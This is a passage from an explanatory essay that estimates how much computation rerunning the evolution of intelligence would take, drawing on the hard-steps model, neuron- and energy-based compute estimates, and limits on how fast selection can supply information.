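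Any of these numbers would be good news for someone who hopes to rerun evolution, because they imply that the evolution of observers did not depend on hundreds of improbable mutations spread over billions of years. If it had, observers would almost always appear at the very end of the window. Ordinary evolution must have been good enough to get from one of the few hard steps to the next.

The λs cancel, so the dates can't show how hard each step was. Hanson illustrates this with people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks' expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about the people who open all five. In these successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual times. The three harder ones each take 0.2 to 0.3 hours on average, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. If we replaced one of the harder locks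 with one that normally takes a million years, the successful attempts would look much the same.

The model implies that a short period is unlikely to contain many hard steps. The dates of the earlier hard steps should be scattered at random over the time before the last one. If there were six hard steps, ending with the appearance of human minds, the chance that one of the other five fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is 5 × 6/4500, or less than 1%. For the 55 to 85 million years since the first primates, the chance is 6% to 9%. So an engineer who had evolved a chimpanzee-level program would probably face at most one more hard step, although that step could be arbitrarily hard.

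In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous extended the equal-spacing result to histories with many branching paths, but warned against relying too much on simple models. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall added to the model catastrophes that can undo a step. Successful planets are then more likely to have completed the fragile steps in quick succession, before a disaster could strike. Shulman and Bostrom note that Carter's formula would then underestimate the number of hard steps, but they think the effect is small at plausible rates of catastrophe.

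Evolutionary dead ends are a more serious problem. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one type in a billion can scale up to human level, and whichever type evolves first fills all the niches. Then all but one planet in a billion would never produce human-level intelligence. The lucky planet would show no delay, so studying the dates of its evolutionary steps could not reveal that it had been lucky.

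### Waiting for oxygen

The strongest challenge to the hard-steps model comes from geology. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but they reply that geologists can think of many.

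Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level, judging by the highest human settlements. Oxygen did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. Animals and cells with nuclei need much less, but they think the air probably held too little even for these during the first half of Earth's history. On this view, each innovation appeared reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and humans appeared late because the atmosphere changed slowly.

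They also question the usual reason for thinking steps such as the origin of complex cells were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Some may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. A group of amoebae called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. It has only three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that this step had happened twice.

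Other steps may have happened only once because the first lineage kept competitors out or destroyed the conditions needed for the step to happen again. For example, life probably needed an oxygen-free environment to get started, so it may have prevented a second origin by filling the air with oxygen.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have been waiting for the right environment, but says their account leaves several facts unexplained. The major steps are spaced fairly evenly, the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left, and we see no sign of other civilisations. Hard steps would explain all three facts, and he thinks the match between the gaps and the remaining time would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

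The first two facts are weaker evidence than they look. Mills and colleagues list five candidate steps separated by an average of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Carter's model predicts a standard deviation about as large as the average gap, so these steps are, if anything, too evenly spaced to fit it. People also chose these five from a long list of possible milestones, sometimes with spacing in mind. Any remaining time from about 0.4 to 1.7 billion years would be within a factor of two of the average gap, so a match isn't very surprising.

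The absence of visible alien civilisations is a better argument for luck. If every step towards human civilisation was likely, there should be a great many civilisations, and Hanson would expect some of them to have spread widely enough for us to see. Mills and colleagues, replying to a related point, say that searches for alien signals have covered very little so far. That is a reasonable reply about radio signals, but less so about civilisations that rebuild whole galaxies. However, the improbable step might still be ahead of us, in which case the empty sky would not be evidence of how hard it was to evolve minds. Telescopes may eventually help by testing whether oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old Earth-like planets, as they should be if Mills and colleagues are right.

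Oxygen could also make the timing evidence more favourable to AI. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years, we appeared only 27% of the way through it. By the same formula, the chance of being this early is 27% if one hard step had to wait for oxygen-rich air, 7% if two did, and 2% if three did. Other hard steps may have come earlier, but few of them would belong to the part of evolution that produced large brains.

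### What luck adds to the cost

Estimates of the computation done by evolution, such as the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, cover only one planet, where intelligence did evolve. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in N, an engineer who reruns the process might need about N attempts. If N were 10^1000, no computer could ever run that many.

But starting again after each failure is wasteful. Earth will stay habitable for only a limited time, whereas a computer can keep a run going and keep the steps already completed. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as tⁿ while that chance is small. With seven hard steps, doubling the length of a run makes success 128 times as likely, whereas simulating two planets instead of one only makes it twice as likely.

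Hanson thinks that life which spreads visibly across space appears about once per million galaxies. If each galaxy has about 10^11 stars with one suitable planet each, the chance per planet is about 10^-17. If evolution had to pass n hard steps, a run would have to last roughly 10^(17/n) times as long to raise this to roughly even odds. Hanson thinks that three to nine hard steps would fit Earth's history. Three steps would add about six orders of magnitude to the computation required, raising 10^41 FLOP to about 10^47. Six steps would add about three orders of magnitude, and nine would add about two.

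The correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude. That figure assumes that the steps were equally hard, which gives the smallest correction for a given total improbability. If a single step accounted for almost all of the improbability, the correction would be close to 17 orders of magnitude, however many other steps there were. The chance per planet could also be far below 10^-17, since a large enough universe will contain observers anyway. On the other hand, some of Hanson's improbability may lie between our present state and visible expansion into space, and an engineer who only wants a human-level mind can ignore that part.

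The engineer can also ignore most luck that came before the first neurons, because writing a neural network doesn't require evolving photosynthesis, and the 10^41 figure starts with neurons anyway. Early luck matters only if real neurons have some essential feature that artificial ones lack. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately, so a very hard step between worms and clever animals is unlikely. The largest remaining risk is that the step from clever animals to people was very hard. Evolution took roughly 600 million years to get from the first brains to human ones. The fossil record would look the same whether this typically takes 60 billion years, which would multiply the computation needed for a rerun by 100, or 600 trillion years, which would multiply it by a million.

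## How much computation would it take to rerun evolution?

Rerunning the evolution of minds on a computer would require simulating a great many nervous systems, because nobody can tell which animals do better without seeing how each one behaves. Most estimates of the computation needed therefore start with how much computing all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did. The two best-known estimates are hard to compare as published because one is an amount of computation per second and the other is a total.

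### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They left out the earlier evolution of cell chemistry, although it may have taken up much of the selection in Earth's history. They cite one dissenter, Eric Baum, who argues that the organisation of the genome is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. That organisation is much older than neurons, so an engineer who starts with neurons has to supply a substitute for it.

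Shulman and Bostrom then estimated how many neurons are alive at any moment. There are about 10^19 insects. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of the total.

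The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that lumps neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple one.

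Finally, they supposed that the computer has one year to get through a billion years of evolution, so it must run 10^9 times faster than nature. If each neuron costs c FLOP/s, the speed required is

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c FLOP/s

Multiplying this speed by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
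|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons lumped together, cheapest case | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments, dearest case | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end appears to be an error. Their inputs give about 10^34, and 10^31 would require a model that uses a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 18 orders of magnitude short of 10^34 and 15 short of 10^31.

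The required speed also depends on the deadline. A computer given ten years instead of one could run at a tenth of the speed and still do the same total computation, so it is better to compare estimates by their totals.

### Counting worms

The evolution anchor comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long report on how much computation it might take to train an AI system with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She multiplied three numbers:

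10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that nervous systems are about as old as animals, or roughly 600 million years. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down. The 10^21 animals are nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, or connections between neurons, so her figure of 10^4 FLOP/s works out to a little more than one operation per synapse per second.

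Human brains add little to an estimate based on nematodes. Cotra estimated that a human brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the 7 billion people alive when she wrote were together doing 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But there were no people for almost the whole period, and before agriculture there were only about 10^7, by Shulman and Bostrom's figure. Their brains together did about a thousandth as much computing as the nematodes.

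Most of those worms were not our ancestors, but an evolutionary search has to simulate them too. Suppose each worm lives for 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. There is then time for 10^10 generations of 10^21 worms, which makes 10^31 candidates. Simulating each one takes 10^4 FLOP per second for 10^6 seconds, or 10^10 FLOP, which an ordinary laptop could do in under a second. The total, 10^41 FLOP, is enormous only because there are so many candidates. Baum very roughly estimated that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, so 10^31 is not excessive.

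A fair comparison of the two estimates should assume the same computation per neuron. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying that to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons over a billion years gives 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's total. The longer period accounts for a factor of about three, and the larger number of neurons accounts for the rest, since 10^21 worms have only 3 × 10^23 neurons.

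Most of the extra neurons belong to insects, which Cotra's sum leaves out. Whether that matters depends on the number of neurons in a typical insect brain. If the average insect has 3,000 neurons instead of a fruit fly's 100,000, all insects together have 3 × 10^22 neurons, a tenth as many as the worms.

The computation needed to simulate each neuron affects the total much more than any of these factors. The length of the period is uncertain by a factor of two or three, and the number of nematodes by a factor of ten in either direction, but the neuron models in the table differ by ten orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Estimates for whole brains vary similarly widely. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* notes that the study of the human brain Cotra relied on cites estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21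 FLOP/s.

Cotra wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and she gave her estimate of the computation needed, relative to evolution's, a very wide distribution, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She noted that her total left out some computation, such as simulating the forerunners of true neurons. In early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might even take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She could also have lowered the total for other reasons, but she left it alone and called this "an easy fudge" to make up for the omissions.

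### Counting energy

We can also estimate the computation by ignoring the animals and calculating how much the available energy could have powered. This relies on Landauer's principle, a 1961 result about the heat a computer must give off when it erases information.

To erase a bit, a computer takes a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 and forces it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so it has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder to fall, so the computer has to create at least as much disorder elsewhere, which it does by giving off heat. The minimum energy is

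k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore pay for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, the benchmark given in *Bits per Joule*.

Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases information. If a computer adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the answer, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 2 and 5 also add up to 7. In principle, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could avoid the limit.

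*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies the principle to the Earth as a whole. Ahuja and Schmidt give the figures, which they credit to Ege Erdil. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, this would pay for 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K;
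- two to three because each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four to five because real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum;
- two to three because most of the energy did not go into evolution.

These reductions add up to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil settled on 10^45 FLOP.

Only the temperature correction follows from physics alone. With only that correction, the limit is about 10^54 erasures in a billion years, which is too high to be much use. The other reductions are judgements, though the one for inefficiency looks reasonable for brains. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at the Landauer limit it could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts its actual rate at roughly 10^15 to 10^19 bits a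 second. That is between 700 and 7 million times below the limit, and Erdil's factor of 10,000 to 100,000 falls in the middle of that range. When Ahuja and Schmidt varied the inputs, the Landauer method gave estimates from 6 × 10^35 to 6 × 10^46 FLOP.

They tried to narrow the range by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human. In one version they divided the brain's FLOP by the energy the brain uses, and in the other by all the food energy a person takes in. They argued that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, since much of the sunlight never reaches anything alive, so multiplying the Earth's energy by the human rate should give an upper bound. Their answers were 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^40 for the whole body, with best guesses about a thousand times lower.

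The published upper bounds are two to three million times lower than the method seems to give. A 20-watt brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth takes in 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, so the bound should be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using a whole body's power of roughly 100 watts instead gives about 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The discrepancy matters because, if the published bounds were correct, Cotra's estimate would be a little too high and Erdil's would be impossible.

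*Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind the published figures, also starts from the Earth's energy budget, so some further discount must account for the difference. Part of that discount could be for sunlight that evolution never used. However, Erdil's discount for this, two to three orders of magnitude, would only lower the brain figure to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45.

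An upper bound has to hold even if its uncertain inputs turn out badly, and these two don't. Both depend on a discount of about a million and on a figure for the brain that could be too low by several orders of magnitude. They also limit only the computing that animals did, and Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed", and they posted their summary as an unpolished draft. The closeness of their numbers to 10^41 is not independent support for Cotra.

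### The world around the brains

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objected that a computer can't work out how an animal's neurons behave without also simulating what the animal senses. For example, a program that learns to play Go needs a board as well as a player.

Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be, so he gave a wide range. The low end was Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, which runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The high end was an Earth-sized planet simulated as precisely as meteorologists simulate the atmosphere.

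Running one copy of Minecraft for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt did the same calculation for a supercomputer that simulates the global atmosphere and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Sempere also mentions a newer weather and climate machine that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would raise the figure to 6 × 10^32 FLOP. Even this is less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41.

But worms couldn't live in any of these worlds. A global weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are kilometres across, while a soil nematode moves through films of water between grains of earth. The expensive part is the detail around each animal, and that cost grows with the number of animals. If the computer spends r operations on an animal's surroundings for every operation on its brain, the total becomes

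10^41 × (1 + r) FLOP

When r is 1, the total doubles, which makes no difference to an estimate this rough. Each worm then has 10^4 FLOP/s for its surroundings. Spread over the Earth's surface, this comes to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for every plot ten metres square, about what a graphics processor can do. That would be enough to simulate a detailed landscape with a few large animals, but each square metre would also contain 2 million worms.

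Suppose a modest graphics processor, running at 10^11 FLOP/s, simulates each worm's surroundings. Then r is 10^7, and the total rises from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. This is probably a large overestimate, since a worm doesn't need realistic graphics. But nobody has shown that r is close to 1 in a world where intelligence would evolve.

Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to answer this question. They spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that might produce intelligent life, then gave up. A smaller planet takes less computation to simulate, but it has fewer habitats and fewer animals in which useful mutations can appear. Skipping the periods when little happened saves time, but it requires knowing which periods those were. They also considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but invisible microbes affected human evolution too.

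According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of a review by Jennifer Lin, Cotra's estimate leaves out three ingredients: a simulated world, bodies with senses and limbs to connect each brain to that world, and a sufficiently broad range of brain designs to search through. Lin thought virtual reality was already good enough that simulating the world and the bodies wouldn't be a technical obstacle. She thought they might account for a significant share of the computation, but didn't estimate how much.

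No amount of computation will evolve human-level intelligence if it needs a kind of brain that the evolving programs can't represent. Brains have complicated feedback connections and change their own wiring during life, and Lin doubted that the neural networks of 2020 came close to covering the same variety of designs.

Lin suggested counting the possible designs and calculating how much computation it would take to search them all. This would give an upper bound, but one too large to be useful. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, with 302 × 301 possible one-way connections between them. Each connection can be present or absent, which makes about 10^27,000 possible wiring diagrams.

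A blogger who writes as Meandering moose went further and argued that a true upper bound has to include molecules, because DNA is what evolution changes. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation. They take 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiply by 10^6 to cover all other life and the environment, and simulate everything for 10^16 seconds at one FLOP per atom per second, which comes to 10^60 FLOP.

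Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP per atom per second is far too low, since atoms affect one another. Chemists who simulate molecules usually use time steps of about 10^-15 seconds, which would add at least another fifteen orders of magnitude. Even without that increase, 10^60 is a million times more than the 10^54 bit erasures that a billion years of sunlight could power at 300 K. The Earth did not need to perform this computation, because it had the actual molecules. Evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it.

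Shulman and Bostrom considered getting the same benefit by letting the evolving programs control robots in the real world, but they rejected the idea. Robots would be expensive and would struggle to survive and reproduce in the wild. They also could not live faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Their main reply to worries about the environment is that a copy of nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence. AI programs already worked in very abstract worlds, such as symbolic mathematics and simple game tournaments. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and testing an animal's abilities there might take far fewer operations than running its brain for a lifetime. Cotra likewise expected the environment to need much less computation than the agent. She thought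 some abstract mathematical environments might need very little computation and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents, though she was not confident.

This seems right as engineering advice. But as with the simpler processes that Chalmers had in mind, the less an artificial world resembles nature, the weaker the evidence from evolution that it would work. So anyone who thinks 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly be enough, because it was enough on Earth, must also count the computation needed to simulate an Earth-like world.

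Simulating the environment may still take less computation than it seems, because for many animals the most demanding part of their environment is other animals. The computer is already simulating the brains of rivals, mates and predators, so those brains need no extra computation.

### The gap to present computers

Published estimates put some of the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies often don't disclose their figures, so newer runs may be larger, but even a factor of ten would make little difference here. In Cotra's estimate, worms perform 10^25 FLOP every second, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cover less than a minute of evolution. Rerunning all of evolution would take 2 × 10^14 times as much computation as one of these training runs.

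If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold each year, roughly their recent pace, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years:

log(2 × 10^14) / log 5 = 14.3 / 0.7 ≈ 20

The next table shows the same calculation for some of the other totals, without the correction for luck, which could add several more orders of magnitude.

| What the estimate covers | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of 5 × 10^26 | Years at fivefold growth |
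|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode brains | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 20 |
| 10^25 very simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^17 | 25 |
| Earth's energy, with Erdil's discounts | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 | 26 |
| Nematodes with a graphics processor each | 10^48 | 2 × 10^21 | 30 |
| Every molecule, at one FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 | 48 |

The last row is a reason to be suspicious of the method, because fivefold growth can't continue for anything close to 48 years. The method implies that by then we could simulate every molecule of life, which would require more energy than the Earth has received in a billion years.

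Much of the fivefold yearly growth in computation has come from spending more money. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, or about 1.4 times as powerful each year. If the computation a dollar buys grows at that rate, spending has to multiply by 3.5 each year to sustain the fivefold growth. If a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $500 million, a run of 10^41 FLOP 20 years later would cost nearly 10^20 dollars, several hundred thousand times what the world economy now produces in a year.

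Suppose instead that spending grows at this pace until a single run costs a trillion dollars, and then stays there. It reaches that level after six years, when a run uses about 8 × 10^30 FLOP. Hardware must then improve by about ten more orders of magnitude, which takes another 68 years at 6.7 years per order of magnitude. The total wait is about 74 years instead of 20, provided that hardware keeps improving steadily throughout.

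Energy is an even more serious constraint. A modern AI chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s uses roughly a kilowatt, including cooling, so it does about 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules. The world generates about 10^20 joules of electricity a year, so this is a billion years' supply. It is also 25,000 times the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a year.

More efficient chips would reduce the energy needed, but even at the Landauer limit, with Erdil's lower figure of 100 erasures per FLOP, the run would take 3 × 10^22 joules at room temperature, or nearly 300 years of the world's electricity. Reducing it further would require reversible computers, much colder computers, fewer erasures per operation, or a search that needs far fewer operations than evolution did.

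The speed of the run is also limited, however many chips are available. A computer that simulates a billion years in one year has a billionth of a second for each simulated second. In that time, a chip running at three billion cycles per second completes only three cycles, and a signal can travel at most 30 centimetres. Simulating a worm that reacts to its surroundings several times a second takes more steps than that, and they have to happen in order, so adding chips won't help. If the run took a hundred years, the chip would have 300 cycles for each simulated second, which might be enough for a worm but would leave very little time to simulate a large brain.

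## How much could an engineer save by guiding the search?

Nobody can run a search of 10^41 FLOP, so evolving a mind on a computer would require a much more efficient search than nature's. This should be possible, because natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence, but it is much harder to estimate how much computation an engineer could save.

### Where natural selection loses time

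Greater intelligence often doesn't lead to more descendants. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and that these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In a very dangerous place, most animals die before they can use what they have learned, so learning brings little benefit. An engineer can remove the energy penalty for brain tissue, keep every candidate alive until it finishes its tests, and score it only on how well it solves problems.

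Much of the selection in nature had nothing to do with brains. For example, immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other. If an infection kills a worm with a slightly better brain, the improvement is lost and has to evolve again. The evolution anchor already leaves out the evolution of metabolism, but an engineer can also avoid deaths like this.

Cotra argues that an animal's number of descendants depends heavily on luck, whereas an engineer could design tests that depend less on it. A standard result in population genetics is that if a new mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a small fraction s, it has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a large population. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time, and has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it spreads.

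An engineer who could measure the 1% advantage would keep the mutation the first time it appeared. But if luck makes scores vary by as much as their average, measuring to within 1% takes about 10,000 trials, which is worse than having to find the mutation 50 times. The engineer has to remove the luck instead of averaging it out, for example by giving all candidates the same test.

Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers, and it doesn't use the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones, though they are often alike. An engineer can record what failed, predict which changes are promising, and stop hopeless trials early. If nine mutants in ten are hopeless and a test can identify them in the first 1% of a lifetime, the average trial takes about 11% of a lifetime. This ninefold saving is useful, but it is only about one order of magnitude.

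Populations can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness, as with the string 00 in the two-bit example. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or provide a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. The tests would help only if the engineer knew which simpler abilities lead to harder ones.

The largest saving might come from smaller populations. Cotra notes that the size of a natural population depends on how many animals its niche can support, which is probably far more than an efficient search needs. If each worm lives twelve days, as assumed earlier, evolution had 10^10 generations of 10^21 worms. Using a population of a million for the same number of generations would reduce the total from 10^41 to 10^26 FLOP, which existing computers can manage.

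However, a small population finds rare combinations of mutations much more slowly. A combination that arises once in 10^21 copies would turn up every generation among the worms, but only once in 10^15 generations in a population of a million. So the saving depends on how often evolution relied on such combinations, which nobody knows.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that engineers could probably save many orders of magnitude of computation, but that "for aught we know" the number could be 5, 10 or 25. Whether the search is feasible under the evolution anchor depends on which of these figures is right.

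| Orders of magnitude saved | Computation left (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 2 billion training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^31 | 20,000 such runs |
| 25 | 10^16 | Ten seconds on one chip doing 10^15 FLOP/s |

People have run evolutionary searches far larger than 10^16 FLOP without producing a mind, so nobody yet knows how to save 25 orders of magnitude, even if it is possible.

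Cotra offers some indirect evidence that engineers can be much more efficient than evolution. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP. By her figures, the nervous systems of our evolutionary past together performed more than that every second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, she argues, AlphaStar should be only as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

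Comparing AlphaStar with a jellyfish by skill at StarCraft favors the engineers, because a jellyfish has to find food and reproduce, not play games. DeepMind also trained AlphaStar mainly by gradient descent, a method described below, and gave it records of human games to imitate. So its success is better evidence of how much engineers can save by using other methods than of how much they can save by guiding evolution.

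### How fast can selection work?

Another way to estimate the saving is to calculate how much information selection can supply in one generation. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, selection keeps half of the children. That seems to supply one bit of information, the same as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If each couple had sixteen children and two survived, selection would supply three bits.

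Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of this kind that he first derived in 1995. He argues that if each couple has N offspring, a species gains less than about log₂(N/2) bits of information per generation in the long run. He measures information by how narrow the range of visible traits in a species is. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes them all blue, the species gains one bit.

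All traits share this limit, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Our ancestors went through roughly 100,000 generations in the past 2 million years, so their brains could have gained at most about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. He concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what was already in the mammalian brain.

This would encourage an engineer who had already evolved something like an ape's brain, but even a small amount of information can be hard to find. If 40 bits help only when all are right, finding them by random guessing takes about a trillion tries.

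The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that the population gains up to about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation, but on the order of √G bits if it comes from recombination.

Suppose the genome has 10,000 bits, all set at random. The average individual has 5,000 good bits, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, is √10,000/2, or 50. Removing the worse half of a bell-shaped distribution raises its mean by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the survivors average about 5,040 good bits. Recombining the survivors' bits restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much.

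Mutation is a worse source of variation because most mutations do harm once a genome is fairly good. Suppose three-quarters of the bits are already good and each child gets k random flips on average. Three flips in four are harmful, so the average child loses k/2 good bits. The flips also make the children differ, and after a few generations selection gains about √k bits from those differences. The net gain is

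√k − k/2

This is largest when k is 1, and even then it is only half a bit.

Worden takes the human genome to contain roughly 10^8 bits, so MacKay's result would allow up to 10,000 bits per generation instead of one. Worden calls it absurd to assume, as that result does, that good bits simply add up. He argues that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is at the very least a product of many terms rather than a sum.

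Multiplication doesn't by itself refute MacKay. His model selects the top half of individuals, so only their ranking matters, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing that ranking. Worden's objection is much stronger when one bad part reduces the whole product to zero, because partial improvements then don't raise the score, as with the string that scored 1 only when all hundred bits were right.

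Both kinds of problem occur in nature. Human height depends on thousands of genetic variants whose small effects roughly add up, so MacKay's model is a reasonable guide to how quickly selection can adjust an existing design. Worden's objection matters more for new organs or new kinds of circuit. Nobody knows whether the evolution of intelligence mostly required new structures like these or adjustments to existing ones.

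Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the one-bit limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but he later added that a simple simulation was failing to match it. The simulation used random recombination, gave each pair of parents four children and kept the top half. So counting deaths is not enough to establish a limit, at least when the population reproduces sexually.

The mathematician John Baez proved a general result that helps explain why recombination matters. *Information geometry 16* shows that the rate at which a population learns information equals the standard deviation of its fitness. A population whose members are all equally fit therefore learns nothing, however many of them die. Recombination speeds up MacKay's population by keeping the differences in fitness large.

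An engineer can use recombination too, and can select more harshly than nature does. By the simple argument above, keeping one candidate in 1,000 supplies about ten bits per generation. But the computer then has to score about 100 candidates for each bit, compared with two when it keeps one candidate in two. Harsh selection therefore reduces the number of generations, which helps when time is short, but increases the computation needed for each bit. To save computation, the engineer needs to learn more from each trial than whether the candidate survived.

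### Problems that are hard for any kind of selection

Computer scientists have asked which problems selection can solve in a reasonable time. Leslie Valiant proposed a precise definition of such problems in a 2009 paper called *Evolvability*. In his model, an organism encounters situations described by n yes-or-no facts, and each situation has a best response. The organism's score depends on how often it gives the best response.

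In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants and estimates their scores from a limited number of experiences. If any mutants score noticeably better than the organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant with about the same score does. Valiant calls a class of behaviours evolvable if this process can get close to any behaviour in the class with numbers of generations, mutants and experiences that grow like n² or n³, say, instead of doubling each time n increases by one.

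Valiant showed that anything evolvable in this sense can also be learned by a restricted kind of learner, which receives averages over many examples but never sees an individual example. Vitaly Feldman then showed that evolvability is equivalent to an even narrower kind of learning, in which the learner receives only a measure of how well each guess agrees with the right answers on average. Selection uses the same kind of information, since a score is an average that doesn't show which responses were wrong.

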